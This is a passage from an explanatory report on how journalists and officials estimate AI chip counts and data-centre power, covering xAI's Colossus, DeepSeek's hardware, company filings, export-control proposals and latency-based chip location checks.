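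The 16,000 figure should not replace the 50,000 figure. Liang was speaking of Huawei chips, "allocation" may include chips that had not arrived, and DeepSeek still seems to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. The size of its Nvidia fleet is as uncertain as it was in early 2025.

### How reporters have worked on these stories

Local reporters got some of the best evidence on Colossus by attending public meetings and telephoning the county. Musk posted about the chips, but only the utility's chief executive disclosed how many megawatts were available and when, in answer to questions from council members.

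Other newsrooms have borrowed methods from analysts and environmental groups. For *A different set of rules*, Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that covers climate and energy, flew a drone with a thermal camera over xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Thermal footage shows which turbines are running, which an ordinary photograph does not. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted turbines fueling AI data centers and polluting communities*, the footage showed more than a dozen turbines running without permits. The foundation funds both Floodlight and the law center, so its page summarizes their work and does not independently confirm it. Thermal footage gives a better upper limit on a chip count than rated capacity does, because it lets the reader exclude idle turbines.

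Semafor and The Information relied on people with inside knowledge, which is often the only way to learn how many chips are running. Although readers cannot verify such sources, they can check the timing and whether the account passes the power test.

Access to the building is weaker evidence for a chip count than it seems. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024) reproduces a tour of the halls that needed approval from Musk and his team, and the visitor warned that he would blur some things and be vague about others. The tour does show that each rack holds 64 H100s and that the racks are in groups of eight. At that density, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,560 racks, which a visitor free to walk the halls could count in an afternoon.

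### What only official powers could settle

No outsider can establish how many chips ran on a given day, how a company wired them together, or whose work they were doing. The people who know have contractual and commercial reasons to stay silent. Several kinds of official power could overcome that silence, to different degrees.

Company filings are the strongest source in regular use. xAI published no accounts as a private company, but its present owner, SpaceX, had to disclose the AI division's finances when it filed to sell shares in 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). Auditors examine the financial statements in a filing, but they do not give the same scrutiny to a count of chips or megawatts elsewhere in the document.

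A company can also delete such figures from a filing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The article suggests that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month, but the money test makes this doubtful. The implied benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt is close to Epoch AI's allowance for construction alone, so the $2.7 million almost certainly excludes the chips, which are the larger expense.

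Customs declarations give a shipment's value and tariff class, so they are more useful for the money test than for counting hardware by model. Prosecutors can demand invoices and shipping papers, so the Supermicro indictment gives firmer numbers than any survey of sellers. But prosecutors look only at the cases they bring, and their allegations still have to be proved at trial.

On-site inspection could settle a count directly, and Nvidia's search for its GPUs at Megaspeed's sites shows what a visit can find. American export officials can check on goods abroad, but in China they need the government's cooperation. In Memphis, a county inspector checking turbines under an air permit has no reason to count GPUs.

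American companies briefly had to report the numbers in dispute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to tell the government the location and total computing power of any cluster above a set size in a single data center. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, so Colossus would have been twice the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

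Two proposals could let officials replace ChinaTalk's weakest estimate, of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, with records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. The rule would bind cloud companies only after the department issues it in final form, and the act only after the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

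Chip location checks are a newer idea. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures the delay. The speed of light in fiber then sets a limit:

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, but a slower reply doesn't prove that it is farther away, because ordinary network equipment also causes delay. An owner can also disconnect the chip. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require makers to build location checks into export-controlled chips. Until Congress enacts such a law, participation is voluntary. Even a mandatory check would show only where a chip is, so it wouldn't reveal whether a company in Beijing was renting a chip in Malaysia.
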